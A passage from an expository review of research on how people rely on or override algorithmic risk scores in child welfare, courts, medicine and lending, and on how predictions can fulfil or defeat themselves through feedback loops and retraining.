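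Measuring how much the wrong labels misled workers requires knowing how often they would have investigated the same families without the label. De-Arteaga and colleagues could not estimate this from earlier reports because they could not reproduce the fault. If workers would have investigated 45% of the wrongly labelled families, the average for all reports, the label caused 12 extra investigations per 100 families. But these families probably looked riskier than average, so the true number may be smaller.

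Among families who deserved the mandatory label, the share investigated jumped by 13 points when the tool arrived. Yet workers investigated about the same share of these families whatever score they saw, even when the removal score was more than 12 points too low. Perhaps the displayed score made no difference because the tool led workers to study the records more carefully in every case, or perhaps too few families had large errors for a difference to show.

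The recalculated scores also included some information that had changed after the call, such as who was suspected of harming the child. If investigations led to some of these changes, a score could look too low partly because the worker had ordered an investigation. De-Arteaga and colleagues think such changes affected the scores less than the false zeros did.

The study suggests that workers coped well because they could still consult the original records and had learned the job before the tool existed. Workers hired later might rely on the tool more. The tool also gave no reasons for its scores. Seeing the inputs might have helped workers notice the false zeros or discouraged them from opening the records. The county's data cannot separate these explanations because all the workers used the same system.

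Overriding a correctly calculated score can be reasonable too. In a 2021 paper, De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues found that hotline workers treated some families as high-risk when models trained to predict removal from home did not rate them as high-risk. A child may need help without needing to leave home, so a tool can predict removals accurately and still miss families the agency should visit.

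### Judges who override risk scores

Many US courts give judges an algorithm's estimate of the risk that a defendant will miss a hearing or commit a crime if released before trial. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) examined what happened when judges overrode the recommendations that came with these estimates. The decisions were made in one US city between October 2016 and March 2020, according to NBER's summary of the study, *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*.

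When the judges overrode the algorithm, 90% of them did worse than it would have, and most were no better at choosing which recommendations to override than if they had chosen at random. Random overrides are what Guo and colleagues call a discrimination loss, because the judges fail to recognise which recommendations are wrong. The other 10% beat the algorithm in both accuracy and fairness. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, gives the number of judges as 62, so the successful group was about six people. They may have been better at identifying what mattered in the information the algorithm did not use.

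Angelova and colleagues had to estimate part of this comparison statistically, because detained defendants cannot miss a hearing. They also evaluated decisions only by misconduct before trial, and judges may have other aims. Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, studied sentencing in Virginia, where judges changed their sentences in response to risk scores but also departed systematically from the recommendations, for example by being more lenient toward defendants of certain ages. A judge may believe that a young man is likely to reoffend and still think his youth justifies a shorter sentence. The shorter sentence is a worse response to risk, but it is under-reliance only if the judge's aim was to reduce risk. Using the scores led to no detectable improvement in public safety and no fall in imprisonment.

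Kentucky introduced risk predictions and recommendations at different times, which helps to show why judges follow recommendations. Before June 2011, judges saw each defendant's predicted risk but received no recommendation. From then on, they also received a recommendation not to require money bail, but only for defendants below a certain risk level. This allowed Albright, an economist, to compare how decisions changed on either side of the cut-off. The recommendations raised the number of lenient decisions in marginal cases by 30% to 40%, although judges already had the risk information.

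Albright suggests that judges face less blame for mistakes when they follow a recommendation. If a released defendant commits a crime, the judge can point out that she followed official advice. This gives her a reason to rely on the algorithm even if she doesn't believe it is more accurate than she is. Participants in laboratory experiments mostly lack this motive.

Researchers in Wisconsin chose at random which cases came with advice. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) describes this as the first randomised trial of risk scores in real criminal cases. A judge deciding whether to require cash bail saw the Public Safety Assessment, a widely used set of risk scores, and a recommendation in some cases but not others. The system produced a recommendation even when the judge did not see it, so the researchers could compare every decision with the recommendation.

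*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) reports how often the system had recommended cash bail in cases where the judge set it. It had done so in 149 of 238 cases (63%) when the judge did not see the recommendation, and in 173 of 243 (71%) when the judge did. Most of the agreement would therefore have occurred without the advice, which added about eight percentage points. Someone with only the cases in which the judge saw the recommendation could not make this comparison, and might conclude that the judge usually set bail because the system advised it.

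De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova also describe earlier research from Maryland courts, where human errors led to wrong sentencing recommendations. Judges tended to accept recommendations that were mistakenly lenient for violent offences and to discount those that were mistakenly severe. By contrast, the hotline workers corrected scores that were too low more often than scores that were too high.

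### Physicians who ignore an AI

Physicians can also ignore useful advice, but the best recent evidence on this from primary care is mostly experimental. Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026), in *AI adoption by human experts*, combined a survey experiment with records from Danish clinics. In the experiment, 372 physicians from 21.5% of Denmark's primary care clinics read about hypothetical patients with symptoms of a urinary tract infection, estimated the chance of a bacterial infection and decided whether to prescribe antibiotics. They then saw a test result and answered again.

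Some physicians believed the result came from a dipstick, a common urine test, while others believed it came from an AI that had analysed the patient's data. The AI was hypothetical and had the same stated accuracy as the dipstick. Physicians changed their estimates 41% less in response to the AI, and about a third of them largely ignored it.

Physicians also misjudged what the AI's results meant. The dipstick reading detects about 81% of infections and correctly gives a negative result for about 58% of patients without one. For a patient with a 50% chance of infection, a positive result should raise the chance to 66% and a negative result should lower it to 25%, so the negative result is more informative. Physicians allowed for this with the dipstick but not with the AI. They responded about correctly to the AI's positive results but too little to its negative ones, so they prescribed antibiotics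 more often after a negative AI result than after a negative dipstick.

Some physicians saw both results and learned that the AI had already taken the dipstick into account. They still treated the dipstick as additional evidence, much as the radiologists in the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues ignored the overlap between the AI's information and their own.

The 41% gap may not reflect a dislike of algorithms. Physicians had used dipsticks for years and had never seen this AI, so they had reason to doubt its stated accuracy. Such doubts would have helped the online workers whom Rastogi and colleagues misinformed about their model. Gaube and colleagues compared advice labelled as coming from an AI with advice labelled as coming from a radiologist, rather than with a familiar test, and found that the label made no significant difference to diagnoses.

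In the observational part of their study, Huang and colleagues linked the survey answers to administrative data and found that the physicians who ignored the AI worked at clinics that used less technology. These physicians otherwise practised and prescribed similarly to their colleagues, so there is no sign that those who rejected the AI were weaker physicians. But the records cover only their ordinary work without the AI, so they do not show how the same physicians would treat a real AI's advice about a real patient, or whether experience would lead them to trust it.

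### Loss of skill in colonoscopy

Relying on an AI may also affect how people work without it. In a colonoscopy, a doctor inspects the large bowel with a camera and removes growths called adenomas, which can turn into cancer. Detection software marks suspected growths on the screen. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced such software, Olympus's ENDO-AID, in late 2021. Afterwards, the date of the examination determined whether the software was on or off.

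Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI assistance, 795 from the three months before an AI system was introduced and 648 from the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4% (95% CI for the difference −10.5 to −1.6 points). Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The researchers suggest that regular use of the AI made the doctors less motivated, focused and responsible when working without it.

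The mix of patients may also have changed. On 1 January 2022, Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme, which left the centres free to take more patients from their waiting lists. The centres performed 1,382 examinations in the second period, including those with AI, compared with 795 in the first. The later patients were slightly younger, and more of them were men. Adjusting for age and sex did not remove the decline, but it cannot correct for unrecorded differences, and the reason for the examination was unknown for 37% of patients.

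The results with the AI switched on add to this doubt. In an earlier randomised trial, the same system raised detection by about 20% in relative terms. If patients and skills had stayed the same, doctors using it should have found adenomas in about 34% of patients (28.4 × 1.2). They found them in 25.3%, less than the 28.4% they had achieved without AI a few months earlier. One explanation is that the later patients had fewer adenomas. In that case, even with no loss of skill, the doctors' expected rate without AI would have been about 21% (25.3 / 1.2), close to the 22.4% they achieved.

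Budzyń and colleagues suggest instead that doctors in the unassisted group of earlier trials may also have been using AI on other days and doing worse without it, which would have exaggerated the software's benefit. If the true benefit is much smaller than 20%, the 25.3% is less surprising.

The decline was also uneven. The detection rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4% among the five women doctors and from 25.2% to 22.4% among the 14 men, whose smaller drop could be due to chance. The women account for about two-thirds of the drop in detections. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that the two centres with the highest initial rates may have fallen so far because chance had raised those rates. Detection of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, did not change, although they were too rare for a precise comparison.

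Later studies have not confirmed the decline. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies between November 2021 and June 2025. The doctors worked first without AI, then with a system called GI Genius, then without it again. The study measured the share of examinations in which they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

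| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. Once the researchers accounted for which doctor performed each examination, these doctors' odds of finding a polyp were about the same after the AI was removed as before they had it. There was therefore no clear sign that they had lost skill or learned from the software. For the experienced doctors, the odds after the AI was removed were 0.93 times those before they had it (95% CI 0.76 to 1.12). This range excludes a fall as large as the one in Poland, where the adjusted figure was 0.69, although the Norwegian before-and-after figures are not adjusted for differences between patients.

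Pedersen and colleagues point out that when the Polish doctors' unassisted work got worse, they were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. The decline may therefore be a temporary lapse in attention that ends once doctors stop using AI. This explanation fits less well with a Japanese study, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), in which a hospital had AI in half of its examination rooms from 2021 to 2023. As in Poland, unassisted examinations continued alongside assisted ones, but detection without AI did not decline over the three years. That study was not randomised either, and the doctors may have improved enough with three years of experience to hide a small decline.

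By October 2026, the review *Augmentation or erosion?* had found only one study, the Polish one, with direct evidence that clinicians lose skill through using AI. Yuichi Mori, who worked on both the Polish and Norwegian studies, said in *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) that more research was needed to confirm the effect.

People may be more likely to lose a skill when they stop practising it altogether. Lenharo describes a 2018 study of accountants who had used an automated system that did not use AI for more than a decade. When the system was taken away, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. The Polish and Japanese doctors, by contrast, continued to examine many patients unaided. Beginners may never acquire the skill in the first place. In a randomised trial by the AI company Anthropic, also described by Lenharo, 52 software engineers completed a coding task and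 then took a quiz on what they had learned. Those who had used an AI assistant scored 50% on average, compared with 67% for those who had worked without one.

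## The theory of predictions that bring about their own truth

A statistical score can fulfil itself, as the rumour about Merton's sound bank did. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that estimates an applicant is likely to default and charges a high interest rate. The higher payments make default more likely. If the bank later checks its forecasts against its records, the score will look more accurate than it was.

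### Four elements

King and Mertens (2023), in *Self-fulfilling Prophecies in Practical and Automated Prediction*, divide such cases into four elements:

1. Somebody treats the prediction as credible, as the bank does when it accepts the score.
2. Somebody uses it, as the bank does when it sets the rate.
3. The thing predicted is sensitive to that use, as the borrower's finances are to the rate.
4. The predicted outcome happens because of that use.

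People may rely on a prediction without evidence that it is accurate, because it is the only one they have, because others rely on it, or because a procedure requires it. A poor model can therefore start a self-fulfilling process as easily as a good one.

A prediction can change the outcome itself or only the way people measure it. A teacher who expects a pupil to do well may set harder exercises, from which the pupil learns more. Or she may teach as before and mark the pupil's essays more generously. The prediction comes true either way, but the pupil has improved only in the first case.

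Merton requires the belief to be false at the start, but King and Mertens do not. If the high interest rate pushes a borrower into default, the prediction has fulfilled itself even if she would have lost her job and defaulted a month later anyway.

### Mistakes that leave no trace

A prediction that a pupil will succeed is self-fulfilling if it helps the pupil succeed, so not all self-fulfilling predictions are harmful. King and Mertens object to self-fulfilling predictions because they hide mistakes. In their example, three police captains receive daily forecasts of where crime will be high, and nobody knows that a software fault has made the forecasts random.

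One captain sends extra officers to the predicted places. They record more crime there than they otherwise would have, so the forecasts look right. A second captain only rotates her officers so that they share the hard districts fairly. She finds no more crime in the predicted places than elsewhere and begins to doubt the software. A third keeps officers away from those places to spare them stress. They record little crime there, so the forecasts look wrong to her too.

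The captain who sent extra officers has no reason to look for a fault. She may trust the software more each month and send still more officers. If the analysts then train the next version on her crime records, her patrols will influence its forecasts. Holding anyone responsible is also hard, because the analysts can reply that they only predicted crime, and the captain that she only responded to the prediction. Both treat the crime rate as something they observe, although her patrols change it.

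A comparison with districts where nobody used the forecasts would expose the fault. King and Mertens accept that practitioners often cannot wait for such a comparison. They are left to check predictions against outcomes, and this check fails when the prediction has influenced the outcome. The problem can arise even when everyone understands the situation. Doctors who withdraw life support because of a poor prognosis know that the patient will die, but after the death nobody can find out whether the prognosis was wrong.

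### A harmful model that looks accurate

Hospitals usually check predictive models with statistics rather than by impression, but the most common statistic can mislead them in the same way. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a hypothetical cancer clinic that gives radiotherapy to all its end-stage patients. Because the treatment has side effects, the clinic decides to reserve it for the patients most likely to survive six months and builds a model to predict who they are.

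Patients with fast-growing tumours have worse prospects, so the clinic has stopped giving them radiotherapy. But fast-growing tumours also respond better to radiotherapy, so the clinic now treats only the patients it could not help.

A hypothetical example shows how using the model can change its accuracy. Suppose 100 patients have slow-growing tumours and 100 have fast-growing ones. When doctors treat everyone, 60 of the first group and 40 of the second survive, and the model predicts exactly these rates. The doctors then treat only patients whose predicted survival exceeds 50%, so the fast-growing group goes untreated and 10 of them survive instead of the predicted 40.

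| | Doctors treat everyone | Doctors treat only those above 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing tumours (predicted survival 60%) | 60 survive, 40 die | 60 survive, 40 die |
| Fast-growing tumours (predicted survival 40%) | 40 survive, 60 die | 10 survive, 90 die |
| Share of survivors with the higher score | 60 of 100 | 60 of 70 |
| Share of those who died with the lower score | 60 of 100 | 90 of 130 |
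| Area under the curve | 0.60 | 0.77 |

The area under the curve (AUC), the usual measure of discrimination, is the chance that a randomly chosen survivor had a higher predicted survival than a randomly chosen patient who died, counting ties as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Van Amsterdam and colleagues show in the 2023 preprint of their paper that, for a model with only two scores, the AUC is the average of the two shares in the table. Thirty more patients have died, and the AUC has risen from 0.60 to 0.77 because the gap in survival between the groups has widened from 20 points to 50.

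If the clinic had instead stopped treating the slow-growing tumours, and 55 of those patients had survived without treatment, five more patients would have died. The AUC would have fallen to 0.58. A clinic that chose between the two policies by AUC would choose the one that caused six times as many deaths.

In this example, the 40% forecast was correct for patients who received the treatment. The doctors wrongly inferred that patients with poor prospects would gain little from treatment, when the benefit was 30 points for them and only five for the others. Telling people how accurate a model is helps them decide how far to rely on its advice about a fact, but it would not have corrected this mistake.

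A rising AUC can also be good news. In the setting that van Amsterdam and colleagues analyse, only one group's treatment changes. The gap between the groups therefore widens either because the better-off group improved or because the worse-off group deteriorated. Which of these happened depends on what doctors did before and whom they now treat:

| Before the model | Doctors now treat | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
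|---|---|---|---|
| They treated everyone | Patients likely to do well | Harm | Benefit |
| They treated no one | Patients likely to do well | Benefit | Harm |
| They treated everyone | Patients likely to do badly | Benefit | Harm |
| They treated no one | Patients likely to do badly | Harm | Benefit |

This does not depend on how accurate the model was on past data. Van Amsterdam and colleagues also ran numerical experiments in which harmful models raised the AUC, sometimes by more than 0.1, without unusually strong treatment effects. But their proofs cover only two groups of patients and an earlier policy of treating everyone or no one, whereas most hospitals already treat some patients and not others. The researchers recommend the table only for judging afterwards whether a hospital may have done harm by introducing a model without a proper test, not for evaluating new models.

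### What calibration can show

Checking the model's calibration would have revealed the problem at the cancer clinic, because the model predicted 40% survival and only 10% of the patients survived. This qualifies King and Mertens's claim that self-fulfilling predictions produce no sign of error. The claim holds for a flat prediction that these patients will die, which would have been right for 60% of them before the change and 90% after it. But a prediction stated as a probability can shift outcomes in the direction it predicts and still be inaccurate.

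However, this sign will disappear if the clinic retrains the model on its recent records. The new version will predict 60% and 10%, matching current outcomes. It will be well calibrated, with an AUC of 0.77, but doctors following it will leave the same patients untreated. The recent records contain no treated patients with fast-growing tumours, so they cannot show that 40% of such patients used to survive.

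Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove more generally that if a model is never retrained and is calibrated both before and after doctors start using it, its use has not changed the outcomes it predicts. Suppose the model gives a group of patients a 40% chance of survival. If it was calibrated before, 40% of such patients survived under the old treatment policy, and if it is calibrated afterwards, 40% survive under the new one. Either their treatment stayed the same or the change did not affect their survival rate.

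Their conclusion that such a model is useless for treatment decisions goes a little too far. A model that led doctors to withdraw radiotherapy only where it had no effect would leave survival unchanged and spare patients the side effects, as the clinic wanted. In more complicated models, where different kinds of patient share a score, some patients could also gain as much as others lose, leaving the average at 40%. Still, a hospital that requires a model to stay calibrated is asking for one that does not change the outcome.

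### Predictions that defeat themselves

Many medical models are meant to help prevent the outcomes they predict. For example, one kind of model predicts which patients will return to hospital, so that staff can help them avoid it. If the help works, the prediction turns out wrong. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) contrasts it with a mortality model, whose high scores can lead doctors to withdraw treatment.

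Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, describe a model that warns when a patient with sepsis is at risk of a dangerous fall in blood pressure within six hours. Clinicians respond with fluids and hydrocortisone, and the fall does not happen. Anyone who then compares the predictions with the outcomes will think the model exaggerates the risk.

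Suppose that, without intervention, 40 of 100 patients in a high-risk group and 10 of 100 in a low-risk group would fall. The AUC is 0.70. If clinicians treat the high-risk group and falls in that group drop to 10, they prevent 30 of the 50 falls. Both groups now have the same fall rate, so the AUC is 0.50, no better than guessing.

As at the cancer clinic, the predicted rate is 40% and the observed rate is 10%. The clinic's figures were for survival, so the gap meant 30 additional deaths per 100 patients. Here they are for a dangerous event, so the same gap means 30 prevented emergencies. The size of a calibration error therefore doesn't indicate harm. Its direction is more informative, but patients can also do better or worse than predicted because the hospital admits different people or changes another part of their care.

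King and Mertens consider self-defeating predictions less troubling than self-fulfilling ones, because people notice the failure and look for its cause. But a hospital that sees such a failure could abandon a model that works. Balcarcel and colleagues recommend recording how often clinicians follow the model's warnings. If clinicians usually do, the model may look inaccurate because they prevented the outcomes it predicted.

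### Retraining and stable points

The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that a public forecast could never be right, because people would react to it and change the outcome. Emile Grunberg, Franco Modigliani and Herbert Simon answered in 1954 that if the outcome changes continuously with the forecast, at least one forecast will still come true after it is published. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) recount this answer in *Performative Prediction*, a survey with the same main title as the paper by Perdomo and colleagues.

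The blood-pressure warnings can illustrate this. Suppose clinicians do more for a patient the higher her predicted risk, so that

actual risk = 40% − 0.6 × predicted risk

A prediction of 40% then results in an actual risk of 16%, but a prediction of 25% results in an actual risk of 25%. If clinicians instead treat everyone above 20% and nobody below, the outcome jumps at that threshold and no prediction comes true. A prediction of 40% leads to treatment, which lowers the rate to 10%. A model retrained on those records predicts 10%, clinicians stop treating, and the rate returns to 40%. Perdomo and colleagues give a similar abstract example, in which the retrained model alternates between predicting 1 and 0 forever.

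Their theory extends the economists' argument to models that make separate predictions for many people. Machine learning normally assumes that the data stay the same whichever model an organisation uses. In performative prediction, the distribution of the data depends on the model in use, and retraining follows the rule

next model = the model with the smallest error on the data that the current model produces

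A model is stable if retraining returns the same model. In the smooth version of the example, retraining moves the prediction from 40% to 16%, then to 30.4% and 21.8%, until it settles at 25%. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable model if the model's influence on the data is weak enough and the measure of error meets certain conditions, such as rising steeply enough away from the best fit. They also show that retraining can fail to converge if any of these conditions does not hold.

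In practice, predictions often strongly influence the outcomes they predict. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) uses the example of a video site that gives more prominence to videos with a high predicted watch time. Suppose a video would get ten minutes of watch time from its quality alone, and each predicted minute adds half a minute through prominence. With repeated retraining, the prediction settles at 20 minutes, twice what quality alone would produce. If each predicted minute adds 1.2 minutes instead, the predictions grow without limit.

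Hardt proves that a penalty on large predictions can stop this growth, however strong the influence. With a penalty that halves each new estimate, the prediction for this video settles at 12.5 minutes. If prominence affects all videos equally, a video half as good would get half that prediction, so the ranking reflects quality. But the predictions are too low, since people would watch this video for 25 minutes. Such a penalty may suit a site that only needs a ranking, but it would mislead a doctor who needs to know a patient's actual risk.

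A model can reach a stable point without being a good model. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers, because the data a stable model produces never contradict it. Balcarcel and colleagues' other example shows how this can harm patients. A hospital offers ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, only to patients whose predicted chance of survival is at least 10%. The model predicts a 9% chance for a patient with severe lung failure who has had a stem-cell transplant. She does not get ECMO and dies, as do others like her. After retraining, the model predicts a 0% chance for such patients.

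Suppose ECMO has meanwhile improved, and 30% of these patients would survive with it. A model that predicts 30% survival would be stable, because patients would get ECMO and 30% would survive. The model that predicts 0% is also stable, because no patients get ECMO and none survive. Retraining from 9% reaches 0% and stays there. The 0% model is even more accurate than the 30% model, because it is right about every patient.

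Perdomo and colleagues call a model optimal if it has the smallest error on the data it produces itself, so the word refers to accuracy and not to anyone's welfare. A stable model need not be optimal in this sense either. In a simplified version of their example, the chance that a coin lands heads depends on the forecast:

chance of heads = 60% + 0.2 × (forecast − 50%)

The stable forecast is 62.5%, and the coin then lands heads 62.5% of the time. A forecast of 66.7% produces heads 63.3% of the time, so it is less well calibrated, but its average squared error is slightly lower (0.2333 against 0.2344) because it makes the coin more predictable. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call reducing error in this way steering, as opposed to learning. A company that judges its model only by accuracy can improve its results by making people easier to predict.

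A stable model can be less accurate than the optimal one, by an amount that depends on the case. Perdomo and colleagues prove that the two models are close if the predictions' influence is weak and the error measure meets their conditions. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) describes other cases in which the difference in error can be arbitrarily large, and some in which retraining converges to the model with the greatest error.

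### How reliance sets the strength of the loop

"Without employment, a prediction is inert," King and Mertens write. A score that nobody acts on or learns of cannot change an outcome, however wrong it is. At the cancer clinic, the harm grows with the share of patients with fast-growing tumours whose doctors follow the model:

| Share of these patients whose doctors follow the model | Deaths among 100 patients with fast-growing tumours | AUC |
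|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60 | 0.60 |
| 50% | 75 | 0.68 |
| 100% | 90 | 0.77 |

The model's apparent accuracy therefore improves as the doctors rely on it more, which could encourage them to rely on it further.

The table assumes that doctors override the model at random. Suppose they treat 30 of the 100 patients against its advice. If these are the 30 whom treatment would save, nobody dies because of the model. If the doctors choose at random, they save on average nine of the 30 patients who could be saved, and the other 21 die. In both cases they follow the model 70% of the time. The damage from a self-fulfilling prediction therefore depends on when doctors follow the model as well as how often, as do the losses that Guo and colleagues measure.

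*Evaluating Prediction Model Impact Using Observational Data* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) traces the steps between a model's score and a patient's health. The clinician has to consider the recommendation, decide whether to follow it, and get the treatment to the patient, who may refuse it. The model's influence can stop at any of these steps. Installing a model does not show that anyone looked at its output. A treatment that matches the recommendation also does not show that the model influenced the doctor, and the same is true of any agreement between a person and an AI.

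Simulations let researchers vary reliance while keeping everything else the same. Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, used intensive-care records to simulate a model that predicts death. Whenever the model wrongly predicted that a patient would die and the clinician trusted it, the simulation recorded a death, as if the patient had received only palliative care. At first, the model gave false alarms for 20% of survivors. With full trust, this rate kept rising as the researchers retrained the model on the altered records, while the AUC stayed about the same. The effect was considerably smaller when clinicians were sceptical. The simulation exaggerates the danger in one respect, since not every patient whom doctors wrongly give up on will die.

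Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022), in *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, simulated warnings that save lives. When only 5% of correct warnings prevented a death, one round of retraining lowered the AUC from 0.82 to 0.74. Patients with dangerous symptoms had begun to appear in the records as survivors, which made deaths harder for the new model to predict. Part of the drop may have come from the simulation's assumption that staff neglected some patients with low scores. Because of this neglect, 1% of patients correctly predicted to survive died instead, regardless of how many warnings staff acted on.

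Relying on a model can also delay noticing that it has stopped working. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022) reports simulations of three levels of reliance: treatment was unrelated to the score, its probability matched the predicted risk, or it went to nearly everyone with a predicted risk above 50% and almost nobody below. Stronger reliance made the fault much slower to detect when the true risk had changed mainly for the highest-risk patients, but made little difference when it had changed equally at both ends of the scale.

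### What to measure instead of accuracy

Van Amsterdam and colleagues argue that hospitals should judge a model by how it changes treatment decisions and, as a result, patient outcomes. The best test is a cluster-randomised trial, which randomly assigns whole hospitals, wards or groups of clinicians to work with or without the model. At the cancer clinic, such a trial would show survival of 35% with the model and 50% without it, whatever the AUC.

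Balcarcel and colleagues also favour such trials but note that they are expensive and can take years, by which time the model may be out of date. Comparing patients before and after the model's introduction is quicker, but other changes in the same period can distort the result, as the end of Poland's screening programme may have done in the colonoscopy study.

Trials and comparisons of records both need a precise question. Yang and colleagues consider "model-guided care versus usual care" too vague because it does not specify whether clinicians may override the model or whether patients receive the treatment their doctors choose. A model could help if everyone followed it but have no effect in a hospital with too few beds. It could also do harm when followed strictly but help when doctors correct it. To distinguish these cases, a hospital would have to record who saw the recommendation,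 what the doctor intended and what treatment the patient received. Routine records often contain only the treatment received.

A hospital can also use a model that estimates how a patient would fare with a treatment and without it, rather than how she will fare under the usual care. Balcarcel and colleagues call this prediction under intervention. For the cancer clinic, the model would give 40% with treatment and 10% without it for fast-growing tumours, and 60% and 55% for slow-growing ones, so the doctors would see whom the treatment helps. The clinic could not have built this model from its own records, because it had treated everyone. It would have needed data from a randomised trial, or from hospitals that treated only some of these patients. At those hospitals, the treated and untreated patients might differ in ways that nobody recorded.

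## Evidence that scores change the people and outcomes they describe

The theory explains how a prediction can change its own outcome, but only experiments and records can show by how much. A score can change an outcome when people adjust their behaviour after learning their own score, or when someone else acts on it, as the doctors did at the hypothetical cancer clinic. Users can also pick up a system's errors and repeat them in decisions they make without it.

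### People who learn their own score

Regulators increasingly want organisations to tell people when an algorithm has scored them. In *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall*, Bauer and Gill (2023) tested whether this knowledge changes the behaviour that the algorithm predicts. They had 566 online participants play the borrower in an investment game. An investor starts with 10 units of money, worth 10 cents each, and either keeps them or sends them all to the borrower. The money triples when sent, so the borrower receives 30 units and can return any amount, including nothing. The investors were 25 people who had made their choices in an earlier study, and the borrowers' decisions affected real payments.

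The borrowers first answered questions about 15 personal traits. A random forest, a machine-learning method that combines many decision trees, used 12 of the answers to predict whether each borrower would return more than 10 units, the amount above which investing is profitable. Its predictions had been correct about 63% of the time on test data from German students.

One group of borrowers received no prediction. The other four groups differed in whether the prediction came from the algorithm or from human experts, and whether the investor had seen it before investing. Before learning which prediction they had received, borrowers in these groups said how much they would return if it was favourable and how much if it was unfavourable. Bauer and Gill could therefore observe responses to predictions that the model had not made.

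| Source of the prediction | Did the investor see it? | Returned after a favourable prediction | Returned after an unfavourable prediction | What borrowers thought the investor expected after an unfavourable prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No prediction | – | 12.15 | 12.15 | 12.56 |
| Algorithm | Yes | 13.45 | 9.13 | 5.79 |
| Algorithm | No | 13.22 | 10.45 | 9.14 |
| Human experts | Yes | 13.77 | 12.03 | 6.37 |
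| Human experts | No | 13.58 | 10.74 | 10.27 |

When the investor had seen the algorithm's prediction, borrowers' behaviour shifted toward it. They returned 11% more than the group without a prediction when the prediction was favourable, and 25% less when it was unfavourable.

Bauer and Gill propose two causes. People may anchor on the prediction. They may also use uncertainty about what others expect as an excuse to behave selfishly, which is called moral wiggle room. For example, a borrower who knows that the investor saw a warning and invested anyway can tell herself that he does not much care about getting his money back.

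Comparing the groups separates these causes. If the investor never saw the prediction, the borrower can't infer from the investment how the investor regarded it, so the borrower has no such excuse and only anchoring can operate. In this case, unfavourable predictions lowered repayments by 1.70 units. When the investor had seen the prediction, repayments fell by a further 1.32 units, which Bauer and Gill attribute to moral wiggle room. After a favourable prediction, the borrower has nothing to excuse, and whether the investor had seen it made no significant difference.

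The evidence for moral wiggle room is a statistically significant difference between two groups, but the evidence for anchoring is weaker. After adjustment for age, gender and other traits, the 95% confidence intervals for the effects of the algorithm's unseen predictions both just include zero. The groups with human experts shifted by similar amounts, which makes chance a less likely explanation. But the shift toward the prediction may not be anchoring, because each borrower considered both predictions and the contrast may have suggested that the researchers expected different answers. Borrowers were also responding to a prediction they might receive, which could affect people less than one they had actually received.

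### Why borrowers responded differently to human experts

The "human experts'" predictions came from a simple statistical rule that imitated the judgments of 35 researchers in psychology, economics and information systems. Borrowers returned 12.03 units when the investor had ignored an unfavourable prediction from these experts, almost as much as the group without a prediction, but only 9.13 when he had ignored one from the algorithm.

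Bauer and Gill explain this by what borrowers thought investors believed. Borrowers considered the two sources about equally accurate, but guessed that investors would put the experts' accuracy at 73% and the algorithm's at 64%. Ignoring a source looks like a generous risk that deserves a reward only if the investor trusts that source. Bauer and Gill call the expectation that other people distrust algorithms "second-order algorithm aversion". It was mistaken, since the investors expected both sources to be right about two-thirds of the time.

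This explanation raises a problem for another part of their account, in which predictions change repayments by changing what borrowers think the investor expects. Borrowers thought that an investor who had ignored the experts expected only 6.37 units, close to the 5.79 in the algorithm group, yet they returned almost twice that. Something other than the investor's supposed expectations must have influenced them, perhaps gratitude, as Bauer and Gill suggest, or a wish to prove the experts wrong, which they also mention.

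### Why wrong scores did most of the work

Bauer and Gill next divided the borrowers by a survey question about how readily they return favours. Among those who said they readily return favours, borrowers without a prediction returned 13.73 units, while those who saw an unfavourable prediction that the investor had also seen returned 9.49. Among the less willing borrowers, a favourable prediction raised repayments from 9.41 to 12.46. Predictions that agreed with the survey answer had no significant effect on either group.

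Part of this pattern arises because the prediction covers only whether a borrower will return more than 10 units. A borrower who would otherwise return 14 can move toward an unfavourable prediction by returning less, but one who would return 9 already fits it. The labels "right" and "wrong" are also rough. For borrowers without a prediction, the survey answer correctly indicated whether they would return more than 10 units in only 63% of cases, so some of the "wrong" predictions were probably right.

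These shifts made the algorithm look better than it was. Its area under the curve was 0.567 in the group where predictions were not disclosed and 0.603 in the group where both borrowers and investors knew them. An investor who judged the model by that record would have slightly more reason to rely on it.

However, an unfavourable prediction can lower a repayment only if the investor invests anyway, which investors in the earlier study did in 15.4% of cases. In the other cases, the borrower received nothing and could not show what she would have returned. This is the selective labels problem again, and for most people with bad scores it matters more than any change in their behaviour.

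### Teacher expectations

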